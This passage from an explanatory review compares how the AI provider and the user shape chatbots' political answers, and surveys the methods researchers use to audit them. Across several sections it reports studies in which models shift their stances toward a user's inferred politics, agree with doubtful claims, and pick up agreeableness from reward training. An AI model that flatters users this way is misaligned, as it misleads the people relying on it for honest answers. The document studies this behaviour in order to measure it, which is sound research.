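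Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a difference between Gemini and Grok could come from how they described a politician or from how they rated the description. Using a single judge for all the descriptions would have separated these two causes. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify the causes of the differences, because most companies reveal too little about how they build their models. Their results could reflect deliberate choices by the provider, but also differences in the models' training text.

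On the user's side, the study varied only the language of the prompt. The simulated user had no age, party or opinion, so the study cannot show that the provider matters more than the user. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, August 2026) later reported that Brazilian researchers had tested 21 models and found that all of them shifted towards the user's political leaning. To compare the provider's influence with the user's, researchers have to vary both in the same test, as one experiment with six AI systems has done.

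Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes that Buyl and colleagues left open. They report six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, and conclude that text from state-controlled media gets into the data on which companies train their models and influences the models' answers. In two audits of commercial models, prompts in Chinese produced more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same prompts in English.

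These findings weaken the idea that a model simply reflects its creator. An American company can pass on a view favourable to the Chinese government without intending to, because much of the available Chinese text contains it. The company could try to correct this in training, so it still has some control. But if several companies train on the same text and none corrects the slant, their models will share it, and comparing providers will not reveal it.

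## The case that the user matters most

A search query is usually a few words long, but a message to a chatbot can also include the user's job, party, religion and opinion, and the model uses all of it to write its answer. On this view, such details change an answer about abortion or immigration more than switching from ChatGPT to Claude would. A user would then get nearly the same answer from both chatbots, though someone else asking about the same issue may get an opposing one.

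### What people choose in search

Research on search engines gives the argument some support. A sock-puppet audit records the pages an engine shows, but its simulated users have no preferences, so it cannot record which pages a person would open. Robertson, Green and colleagues recorded both the pages people were shown and the pages they opened in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022; published in *Nature* in 2023). American volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results they saw in everyday use around the 2018 and 2020 elections. It captured 105,327 result pages from 276 people in the first period and 227,659 from 459 people in the second.

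The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared its links on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table gives the difference between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the Google results people saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

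Google showed both groups similar news, but they chose to read different news. The 2020 gap in what Google showed was about the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* on this scale. Even that gap came partly from the users. The small difference in 2020 between the news shown to strong Republicans and to independents lost statistical significance once Robertson and colleagues accounted for people's search terms.

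This is good evidence that users' choices matter more than Google's personalisation, but weaker evidence that they matter more than the provider. Google's ranking showed users from both parties much the same mainstream news, they could follow only the links it offered, and nobody tested what the same people would have seen on another search engine.

A chatbot's user has no list of links to choose from. They can influence the answer only through their message or what the system already knows about them. The argument that the user matters most therefore depends on chatbots adapting to their users much more than Google's ranking did.

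### How training produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to move its answers towards the views it attributes to the user. The usual explanation is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company has its chatbot write two or more answers to the same message and asks people to pick the best one. It trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If people pick the agreeable answer even slightly more often, the reward model learns to rate agreement higher, and training makes the chatbot more agreeable even if nobody intended that.

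*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, examined three public collections of such human choices. The researchers graded how far each answer validated the user's claims. In Anthropic's collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

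Much of this preference is harmless, because raters often favoured agreement with users who were right. But for contested moral and interpersonal claims, the category closest to contested social questions, the gap was 14.7 points in Anthropic's collection and 19.6 in Chatbot Arena, compared with only 3.3 in Community Alignment. How strongly raters prefer agreement seems to depend on which people a company asks and on what topic.

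Companies can also replace the human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write a scoring guide for each. The model's instructions did not mention sycophancy, but its guide for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". For comparison, each value had a second guide that favoured its opposite.

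They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each guide. For every prompt the model wrote a group of answers, and the judge gave answer *i* a score $r_i$. The training compared that score with the group's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero.) Answers with a positive value become more likely and those with a negative value less likely. Dividing by $\sigma$ means that small differences in score still count. If a judge finds all the answers about equally good but gives agreeable ones a fraction of a point more, training makes agreeable answers more likely.

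After 1,000 training steps, models agreed when they should not have in 39.9% of test cases if they had been trained to favour the 20 values, and in 36.9% if they had been trained on the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. By the end, each of the 20 values produced more of this agreement than its opposite. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had selected these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. The experiment shows one way sycophancy can arise, but it is weak evidence of how much of the sycophancy in commercial chatbots arose that way.

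### The same question from a different asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much a user's stated identity changes a model's political answers. In April 2026 they used the API, without a system prompt, to give three questionnaires to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The first was the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. The second was a 25-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that sorts people into political types. The third was 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of 2017 to 2021, for which the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered.

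The researchers used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a model's answer was from each party's answers. When a model picks a single option, this is the average number of steps between that option and the ones people picked. Suppose a question has four ordered options and the model picks the first. If 60% of Democrats picked the first, 30% the second and 10% the third, their answers are on average 0.5 steps from the model's. If Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across the four options, their average is 2 steps. Dividing by the maximum of three steps gives distances of 0.17 and 0.67, so the model's answer counts as closer to the Democrats.

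In the first phase, the models received each question without any introduction, as in most earlier audits. All six leaned left on all three questionnaires. On the Pew survey questions, they were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of items, and on 75–82% of the 293 items that divided the parties most.

The second phase used the 500 survey questions with the largest partisan gaps and repeated the two shorter questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel asked each question under six conditions, which brought the total to 30,990 responses. In one condition they again gave only the question. In the other five they put one sentence about the asker before it, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table shows the results for the survey questions.

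| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 70–77% | |
| University researcher auditing AI | about the same | within ±5 |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | +10 to +17 |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | −28 to −62 |

The remaining two askers, a researcher from a progressive think tank and one from a conservative think tank, produced the same pattern on a smaller scale. On the Political Compass Test, which runs from −2 (furthest left) to 2 (furthest right), introducing the asker as the conservative researcher moved GPT-5's score from −1.07 to 0.47 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.26 to 0.73. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, at −0.50.

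This result is the strongest evidence for the user view. When nobody said who was asking, the six models' shares lay within 7 points of each other, and the conservative introduction moved every one of them by at least 28. GPT-5 was one of the two models that moved most, although under OpenAI's own rules objectivity should not change with hints about what a user wants to hear. The shift is also much larger than the noise. Törnberg and Schimmel ran the main conditions three more times, and the typical variation between runs was about a fifth of the average shift, even with the conservative asker, where answers varied most.

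All six models moved further for the conservative asker than for the progressive one in every version of the calculation, partly because they started close to the Democrats and had little room to move left. The size of the difference is unclear. By one calculation, the conservative introduction moved answers eight times as far towards Republicans as the progressive one moved them towards Democrats. A second calculation, which uses only the distance from Democrats, gives a ratio of about 13. When the researchers averaged the four runs, the progressive introduction had no overall effect on that distance, so there is no meaningful ratio.

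One objection is that a model that receives "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" may treat this introduction as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. They argue that it isn't the only cause, partly because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. This evidence is weak because it comes from six models, and any model that starts further left has further to move if they all end up in a similar place. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not set out both sides as a chatbot normally might. The shift in an ordinary written answer could be much smaller.

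### Whether a bare question has a neutral asker

Search auditors treat a browser without history as a neutral user. Törnberg and Schimmel claim that chatbots have no neutral user, because a model treats even a question with no introduction as coming from a certain kind of person. To test this, they took the 30 most partisan survey questions and asked each model which option the person asking wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models named the option Democrats favour 75% of the time and the one Republicans favour 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time when the asker was introduced as progressive and 19% of the time when the asker was introduced as conservative.

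They also asked the models to describe the likely asker. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or similar figure, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. This fits the finding that introducing the asker as a university researcher changed almost nothing. If the claim is right, the left lean that many audits report is partly sycophancy towards the auditor.

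The evidence for this last step is mixed. On average, the models rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. The 75% could also arise simply because a model, when asked what someone else wants to hear, names the answer it would give anyway. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that such reports may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers.

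Törnberg and Schimmel also tried three askers without any stated politics: "an ordinary American", a student doing civics homework and a retiree filling in a survey. These moved answers by −0.01 to 0.04, on the same scale where the conservative introduction moved them 0.47 away from Democrats. An auditor can't prove that any simulated user is neutral, but several plausible candidates give nearly the same result. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the left lean would disappear with a truly neutral asker. The practical lesson for chatbot audits is to vary the asker and report the whole range of answers.

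### A stated opinion and a political profile

Users can influence an answer by stating their party or by stating an opinion, and an experiment that uses only one will miss some models' sycophancy. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, varied the two separately in 13 models. They wrote 450 political dilemmas with the help of GPT-4.1 and attached a short, balanced news item to each. The models commented on the item in up to 200 words. One condition included only the item, and the others added a description of the user, a first-person opinion from the left or the right, or both.

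The descriptions came from Pew's nine political types and were more than party labels. The one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", for example, covered the group's age and ethnicity as well as its politics. The prompt presented this as the background of the user the model was writing for, which comes close to inviting a tailored answer. When an opinion came with a profile, GPT-4.1 wrote it in that group's voice. Opinions without a profile contained no group markers. Three LLM judges scored every comment from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

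All 13 models shifted their answers towards the politics of the user's profile, even though the user had not expressed a view. Most also shifted towards an opinion the user stated, but the models that shifted most towards the profile were often not the ones that shifted most towards a stated opinion. The table shows the distance between three of the models' average answers to right-wing and left-wing users.

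| Model | Political profile only | Stated opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across all the models, the two kinds of influence had a correlation of −0.76. A test based only on stated opinions would rate Kimi K2.5 as resistant to its users, since its answers moved slightly away from the opinions they stated. The prompt may have caused this by placing the opinion beside the news item as a separate text, where a model could take it as something to criticise.

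Giving a model both the user's profile and opinion moved its answers about as far as the stronger of the two did alone. When the two conflicted, the answers sometimes followed the profile. When a user had the profile of a committed conservative but expressed a left-leaning opinion, answers from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right. In those cases, what the models associated with a group affected the answers more than what the user had written.

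The judges also marked two kinds of one-sidedness. With only the news item, 18% of answers treated one position as the only defensible one, and 9% left out one side's facts or arguments. These figures rose to 38% and 28% with a stated opinion, and to 30% and 20% with a profile. Fu and colleagues suggest that users will find the effect of a profile harder to notice, because the answer still looks fairly balanced and they have not stated an opinion for it to echo.

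The scores are approximate. When people rated 100 of the answers to users with both a profile and an opinion, their ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.63. The dilemmas covered the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, but not questions such as abortion or transgender rights. The models might adapt their answers to the user less on those subjects, if companies have trained them to be especially careful there, or they might adapt them more.

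### Slanted wording

Users can also reveal their politics through word choice, as with query polarity in search audits. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests this with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged from each side. On family life, the neutral question is "Are young moms happy?" The charged conservative one asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into thinking of children as a curse, and the charged liberal one asks why conservatives "weaponize" family values against women's rights.

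GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models under test, scored the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The scoring covers five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI reports little or no bias for neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias for charged ones. The most common faults were expressing opinions, one-sided coverage and amplifying the user's slant. The older models' worst-case scores were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3). The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

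Charged liberal questions raised OpenAI's bias scores more than charged conservative ones did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Törnberg and Schimmel, because they measured only how far answers moved left or right, while OpenAI's score counts every departure from objectivity. If an answer already leaned left, more heated language in support of a liberal user could raise OpenAI's score a good deal without moving the answer much further left.

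The five questions on a topic also differ in what they ask. Whether young mothers are happy is partly a factual question, and a good answer to it will differ from a good answer about conservatives' motives. OpenAI's design can show that charged questions produce worse answers, but it cannot separate the effect of a question's slant from the effect of what it asks. Search audits that compare "gay rights" with "gay agenda" have the same problem.

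OpenAI also applied its scoring to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence about those that do.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares responses to pairs of requests from opposite sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. It covers 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether both requests received equally helpful, detailed and well-supported responses. Gemini and Claude scored high, as mentioned above, while Grok 4 scored 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The judge also counted refusals, which ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

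The even-handedness test measures whether a model adapts equally well to both sides. A model gets full marks if it writes a good essay against gun control for one user and an equally good one in favour for another, although the two users read opposite arguments. A high score is therefore compatible with the view that the user matters most. For requests of this kind, Anthropic wants the user to decide which side the answer argues.

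The choice of judge made some difference. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two judges differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic has continued this kind of testing, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, has a section on political even-handedness.

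### Who decides how far a model bends

A defender of the provider view can accept all these shifts and point out that models differ greatly in how much they adapt to the user. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, a political profile shifted Kimi K2.5's answers almost four times as far as Mistral Small's. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, the conservative asker got answers closer to Democrats on about 14% of questions from the models that adapted most and on 43% from those that adapted least. Companies train their models in different ways, and a company that wants less sycophancy can work to reduce it.

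In the widest comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages in which a fictional user made a doubtful claim, and counted how often each model failed to challenge it. They then placed a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 points on average, while someone else's profile had almost no effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

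Even without a user profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Switching models could therefore change this rate more than anything the researchers told a model about its user. However, the rate measures agreement with doubtful claims rather than political stance, and the profiles were synthetic. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a research centre at Princeton University, describes a test on 160 people's own accounts, with ChatGPT's memory switched on and off.

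Providers can try to limit sycophancy through training and system prompts, and Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. But system prompts may change a model's starting position more than they change how far users can move it. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues used system prompts to give five models political personas of their own, based on left-wing, centrist and right-wing types from Pew's list. In three of the models, the persona explained 21–25% of the variation in stance, more than the user's profile did. Yet having a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user could move the answers. An instruction to stay neutral might work better, but the experiment did not include one.

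The reply shows that a user's influence depends on the provider, but not that the influence is small. Törnberg and Schimmel's six models were almost interchangeable for an anonymous user, but for a self-declared conservative, the share of answers closer to Democrats differed by up to 29 percentage points between models. Declaring a party changed that share by about as much in the model that responded least to it.

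## The case that generated answers cannot be compared like search results

Search auditors compare lists of results, in which each result has an address, a rank and often an outside rating of its website. Two chatbot answers to the same question share no such items, so auditors cannot use Jaccard similarity or rank-biased overlap, which measure how much two lists overlap. Nor can raters score an answer in advance, as they can a website, because the chatbot has not yet written it. On this view, researchers must settle what counts as a difference between two answers before they can say whether the provider or the user shapes answers more.

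Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether abortion should be legal. One answers, "Yes. A woman has the right to decide what happens to her own body." The other answers, "Yes. Bans do not stop abortions, they only make them more dangerous." The answers take the same stance but frame it differently, the first in terms of rights and the second in terms of health. Whether they count as the same answer depends on what the auditor wants to know.

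One obvious fix is to treat the words as items. The two answers contain 24 different words between them and share only "yes", so their Jaccard index is 0.04. A third chatbot might answer, "No. A woman has no right to decide what happens to her unborn child." This answer and the earlier one about rights share nine of 16 different words, so their index is 0.56. By this measure, the two contradictory answers are far more alike than the two that agree.

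Word overlap is also noisy. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, repeated yes-or-no questions on five AI search systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. Repeated answers had an average word overlap of only 0.27 to 0.63, depending on the system, even with randomness set to zero where possible. Within five minutes, 9–27% of the verdicts changed between yes, no and mixed. Many of the questions were factual, such as whether a Spanish province borders Navarre, so the noise on contested social questions could be higher or lower.

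Kirsten and colleagues argue that the usual criteria for ranked lists "do not directly apply" to a single generated answer. When they labelled each of Google's top ten ordinary results as yes, no or mixed, all ten agreed for only 16% of the questions. A results page can show opposing answers side by side, and an auditor can average over them. A chatbot either describes the disagreement or gives only one side, and it may give a different side when asked again.

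Researchers have several substitutes for comparing lists. Each captures part of what makes two answers different.

### Scoring the side an answer takes

The most common substitute is a stance score from an LLM judge, such as the far-left to far-right scale that Fu and colleagues used. The "no" answer would score on the opposite side of the scale from the two invented "yes" answers, but those two would get the same score, so the comparison would miss how their framing differs.

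Researchers validate a judge by comparing its scores with those of people or of another judge. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of bias about international conflicts, did both. Two people rated 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' ratings. Their agreement was 0.75 on a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between people and judges was 0.25 lower for Claude and 0.42 lower for GLM-4.7, largely because the researchers had picked some of the pairs for maximal disagreement. The two judges often scored the same pair differently, but their scores led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons.

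Judges can agree and still be wrong. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges whose own positions had ranged from left to right in its early tests, and they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91. The researchers then had them score three control answers on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The left-wing answer averaged 50.1, the right-wing one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. Either the judges share a bias or the balanced answer leaned slightly left, and adding more judges of the same kind could not show which.

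A judge model's consistency over time can mislead in the same way. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgements from 21 models. Many models that gave stable verdicts when asked again also had a strong position bias, so an answer's place in the prompt affected its rating. A judge's rank among the 21 models could shift by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another, so a good record elsewhere is weak evidence that a model will judge answers on abortion well. Agreement between judges can also vary by topic within a single study. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges' stance scores correlated at 0.92 overall but at only 0.40 on gun control.

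In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) examined how judges disagree by giving 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with financial analysts to models from seven providers. Each model scored every transcript on 13 measures, using the same definitions and scales. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment (how positive the text is) but only 0.32 for integrity, an aspect of corporate culture.

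They then split the variation in the scores into three parts. In symbols, the score that judge *j* gives text *t* is

$$x_{tj}=\mu+T_t+J_j+e_{tj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $T_t$ is what all the judges see in the text, $J_j$ is the judge's general tendency to score high or low, and $e_{tj}$ is that judge's particular reaction to that text. On average, differences between texts that all judges recognised accounted for 34% of the variation in scores, the judges' general tendencies for 33% and their particular reactions for 32%. These shared differences accounted for 74% of the variation for sentiment and 13% for integrity.

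These parts do not all threaten an audit equally. If one judge scores both answers, its general tendency cancels out when the auditor subtracts one score from the other:

$$x_{1j}-x_{2j}=(T_1-T_2)+(e_{1j}-e_{2j})$$

The judge's particular reactions remain, and they distort the comparison most when they depend on who wrote the answer. If a judge from OpenAI rates the phrasing of OpenAI's chatbot as slightly more neutral than Google's, its error will look like an effect of the provider.

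Averaging several judges helps with some comparisons. The average of all seven models was reliable enough, by a conventional standard, to rank transcripts on ten of the 13 measures, but it gave dependable absolute scores on only five. An auditor can therefore be more confident in a finding that one answer is further left than another than in a finding that either is neutral. Stricter instructions did not help. When Boustanifar and Mansouri told the models exactly which kinds of words to count, the correlation fell to 0.23, the lowest of all.

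The texts were corporate, and the models were inexpensive and chosen in November 2025. Newer models disagreed less, though the gap remained substantial. Judging whether an answer favours legal abortion is probably closer to judging sentiment than to judging integrity, but that may not be true of judging whether the answer treats both sides fairly.

### Counting refusals separately

An average stance score cannot distinguish a chatbot that never takes a side on abortion from one that argues for it half the time and against it the other half, because both average zero. Auditors therefore need to record refusals, including answers that only list both sides, as a separate outcome.

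A simple version checks how an answer begins. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 debate questions to Google's search engine and to Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. They found that 33.4% of AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results, opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The check is easy to repeat, but it counts an answer as taking a side even if it then presents both sides, and it misses verdicts that come at the end.

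Refusals also affect stance scores calculated from the remaining answers. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), language models voted on Swiss referenda. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of them when given a short summary in German, so Barmettler had to leave it out of the main comparison. With the full official text, it refused only 13%. Mistral Large refused 42% when given short summaries in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. Its share of yes votes was 82% excluding refusals, but would be about 48% if refusals counted as no votes.

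If a chatbot refuses one user more often than another, an auditor who drops the refusals compares answers to different sets of questions. The questions left for the user who was refused more often are likely to be the easier ones, so the stance scores may understate how differently the chatbot treated the two users.

### Measuring what an answer emphasises

An auditor needs framing codes to capture the difference between the answer about rights and the one about health. Such codes come from research on news coverage. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, in which a frame selects some aspects of an issue and makes them more prominent. A frame can define the problem, identify a cause, make a moral judgement or recommend a remedy. In the invented answers, the appeal to a right to decide is a moral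 judgement, and the claim that bans make abortions dangerous identifies a cause.

The researchers first read a sample and write a codebook that describes each frame. Several people then apply it to the same texts, and the researchers measure their agreement and discuss the cases where they differ. A codebook written for a single issue, such as abortion, captures more detail but cannot be applied to another, such as immigration. One that uses general categories, such as morality, economics or security, permits comparisons across issues but may group quite different arguments together.

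People still code text better than language models do, at least on the evidence of Kunjar and colleagues, who tested both on 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox outbreak. Human coders consistently outperformed generative models, and smaller, older kinds of language model sometimes did too. Chatbot answers are shorter and more orderly than news articles, so models might find them easier to code, but an auditor would have to check this by hand.

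Audits of chatbots have begun to use these codes. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) recorded the stance and the general frames of answers from Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4. The frames varied by model, by issue and by whether the answer supported or opposed the policy. The link between stance and frame matters for any comparison between providers, because a chatbot that opposes a policy more often will also use the frames that go with opposition more often.

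A looser measure, which works for both search results and generated answers, is to list the concepts each one mentions. Kirsten and colleagues had a language model identify the concepts relevant to each query and mark which ones each system mentioned. For search, they used only titles and snippets, which are what most people read. Google's ordinary results covered 78% of the concepts on average, and the AI systems covered 71–78%. The average overlap between an AI system's concepts and those in the ordinary results was 60–68%. This measure can detect that an answer left out health risks, but not what an answer said about them.

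Text embeddings promise a single number without any codebook. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*, which is 1 when they point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

*Sentence-BERT* (2019) tested an early embedding model on 6,000 pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. People had rated the similarity of each pair from 0 (different topic) to 5 (equivalent). The correlation between the model's ratings and people's was about 7 points lower when the model had trained on two topics and was tested on the third than when it had trained on all three. An auditor studying a new issue would usually have to rely on a model that had not trained on that issue.

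The main weakness is that embeddings capture an answer's topic much better than the side it takes. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, asked embedding models to find arguments that supported or attacked a given claim. Even for the best model, 39.7% of the arguments it retrieved were on the right topic but the wrong side. Extra training cut this to 2%, but on a separate set of arguments the model then retrieved more arguments than before that took the right side on the wrong topic. Comparing two finished answers is a different task, but the results suggest that an embedding could easily make the same mistake as word overlap and rate the "yes" answer about a woman's rights as closer to the "no" answer about her rights than to the "yes" answer about health.

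### Comparing the sources an answer cites

When a chatbot searches the web, its answer usually links to pages, and the whole search toolkit applies to those links.

Grossman and colleagues used the Jaccard index on 11,500 queries to Google's search engine, its AI Overviews and Gemini. They also repeated 100 of the queries under identical conditions to measure the noise. The table gives the average index for the debate questions and for the repeated queries.

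| Comparison | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| AI Overview and search results, debate questions | 0.24 |
| Gemini and search results, debate questions | 0.11 |
| AI Overview and Gemini, debate questions | 0.10 |
| Search results, repeated | 0.78 |
| AI Overview, repeated | 0.66 |
| Gemini, repeated | 0.46 |

The noise is much greater for Gemini than for ordinary search, but the differences between the three Google products are greater still. By rank-biased overlap, Google's search results were only slightly closer to its own AI products (0.23 and 0.21) than to Bing's (0.14). An audit that treats each company as one provider would hide most of this variation.

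Links can also show differences between companies. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to the chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a detector of AI-generated writing, which flagged about 16% of the pages. The share was 27.8% for pages cited by Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

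They also tried Pangram on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content, and it missed 31.4% of them. If all those articles were AI-generated, the real shares are probably higher. A page written by AI can be accurate. Still, the providers differed greatly, and this was found with the same logic as counting low-credibility websites in search results.

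The comparison cannot show how an answer uses its sources. If all three invented answers about abortion linked to the same page of health statistics, their Jaccard index would be a perfect 1. An answer may also cite a page to reject it, or to support a claim the page does not contain. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, mentions a study that found about 11% of 98,020 claims were insufficiently supported.

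In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, 8.8% of answers had no links. When Kirsten and colleagues made search optional for GPT-4o, it typically cited nothing. The more an answer draws on what the model learned in training, the less an auditor can learn from its links about the provider's influence.

### Counting parties and issues before two elections

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to search engines and chatbots. It counted the politicians, parties and political issues that each named before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the US presidential election that November.

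In the week before each vote, their bots searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo through residential connections in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland, Portugal and 15 US counties. The queries were neutral, such as "european parliament parties" or "who should I vote for US elections 2024". ChatGPT and Copilot received longer, more conversational versions. The researchers collected 4,358 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers (128 for Europe and 77 for the United States), although their methods section gives the number of answers as 174.

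GPT-4o extracted the names, and the researchers checked all the European results and samples of the American ones by hand. Using a survey of political scientists, they sorted the European parties into five groups, from radical left to radical right. Nearly any neutral question about an American election brings up both main parties, so there they also counted issues. They gave each issue *t* a leaning,

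$$L_t=R_t-D_t$$

where $R_t$ is the share of Republican voters who called the issue important and $D_t$ the share of Democrats. If 60% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats chose an issue, for example, its leaning would be 0.25.

A count can show bias only when compared with a fair share, and there is no agreed definition of a fair share. Equal attention for every group would favour tiny parties, while attention in proportion to past election results would favour established ones. Damião and colleagues used both benchmarks, along with current polls and each group's share of news coverage. To measure news coverage, they analysed about 21,500 European and 18,368 American news items.

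In Europe, all four search engines mentioned the radical right at rates far above every benchmark. Its share of Google's mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its share of seats after the previous election and 17 above its share of news coverage. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it received more mentions than all the other groups combined. In the United States, the engines mentioned the two parties about equally often, but 83% of Google's issue mentions were about issues that mattered more to Republicans. Excluding the economy, which was important to nearly everyone, the figure was 62%. The other engines were more balanced.

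The chatbots' answers were closer to the benchmarks. ChatGPT also named the radical right more often than polls and past results would predict, but no more often than the news did. Both chatbots mentioned Green parties more often than most benchmarks suggested. On American issues, ChatGPT's mentions matched voters' priorities more closely than Google's did.

These results cannot establish that chatbots are more balanced than search engines. The 128 European answers came from two chatbots, five countries and four questions, which leaves very few for each combination. According to an appendix, the researchers collected the European answers from ChatGPT's API in June 2025, a year after the vote. The refusal rates are also inconsistent, since ChatGPT's overall rate for the answers collected by hand is 10%, but the lowest rate for any country is 17%.

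The measure also used only headlines and web addresses for search results, but the full answer for chatbots. A full answer has far more room to name several parties. Only 7% of Bing's European results named any political actor, so the breakdown for Bing is based on a small part of what its users saw.

Damião and colleagues did not measure tone, so a headline that warns against Alternative for Germany, a radical-right party, counts the same as one that praises it. They argue that visibility affects how people vote whatever the tone, and cite several studies in support. This is a fair defence for elections, since small parties need attention, but it fails for most contested social questions because answers for and against abortion, for example, both mention it.

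The outside benchmarks are the most useful part of the design, because they revealed a slant that all four engines shared in Europe.

### One set of models, two results

The choice of questions can change the result as much as the choice of measure. Barmettler compared real Swiss referenda with a questionnaire, the kind of test on which models usually lean left.

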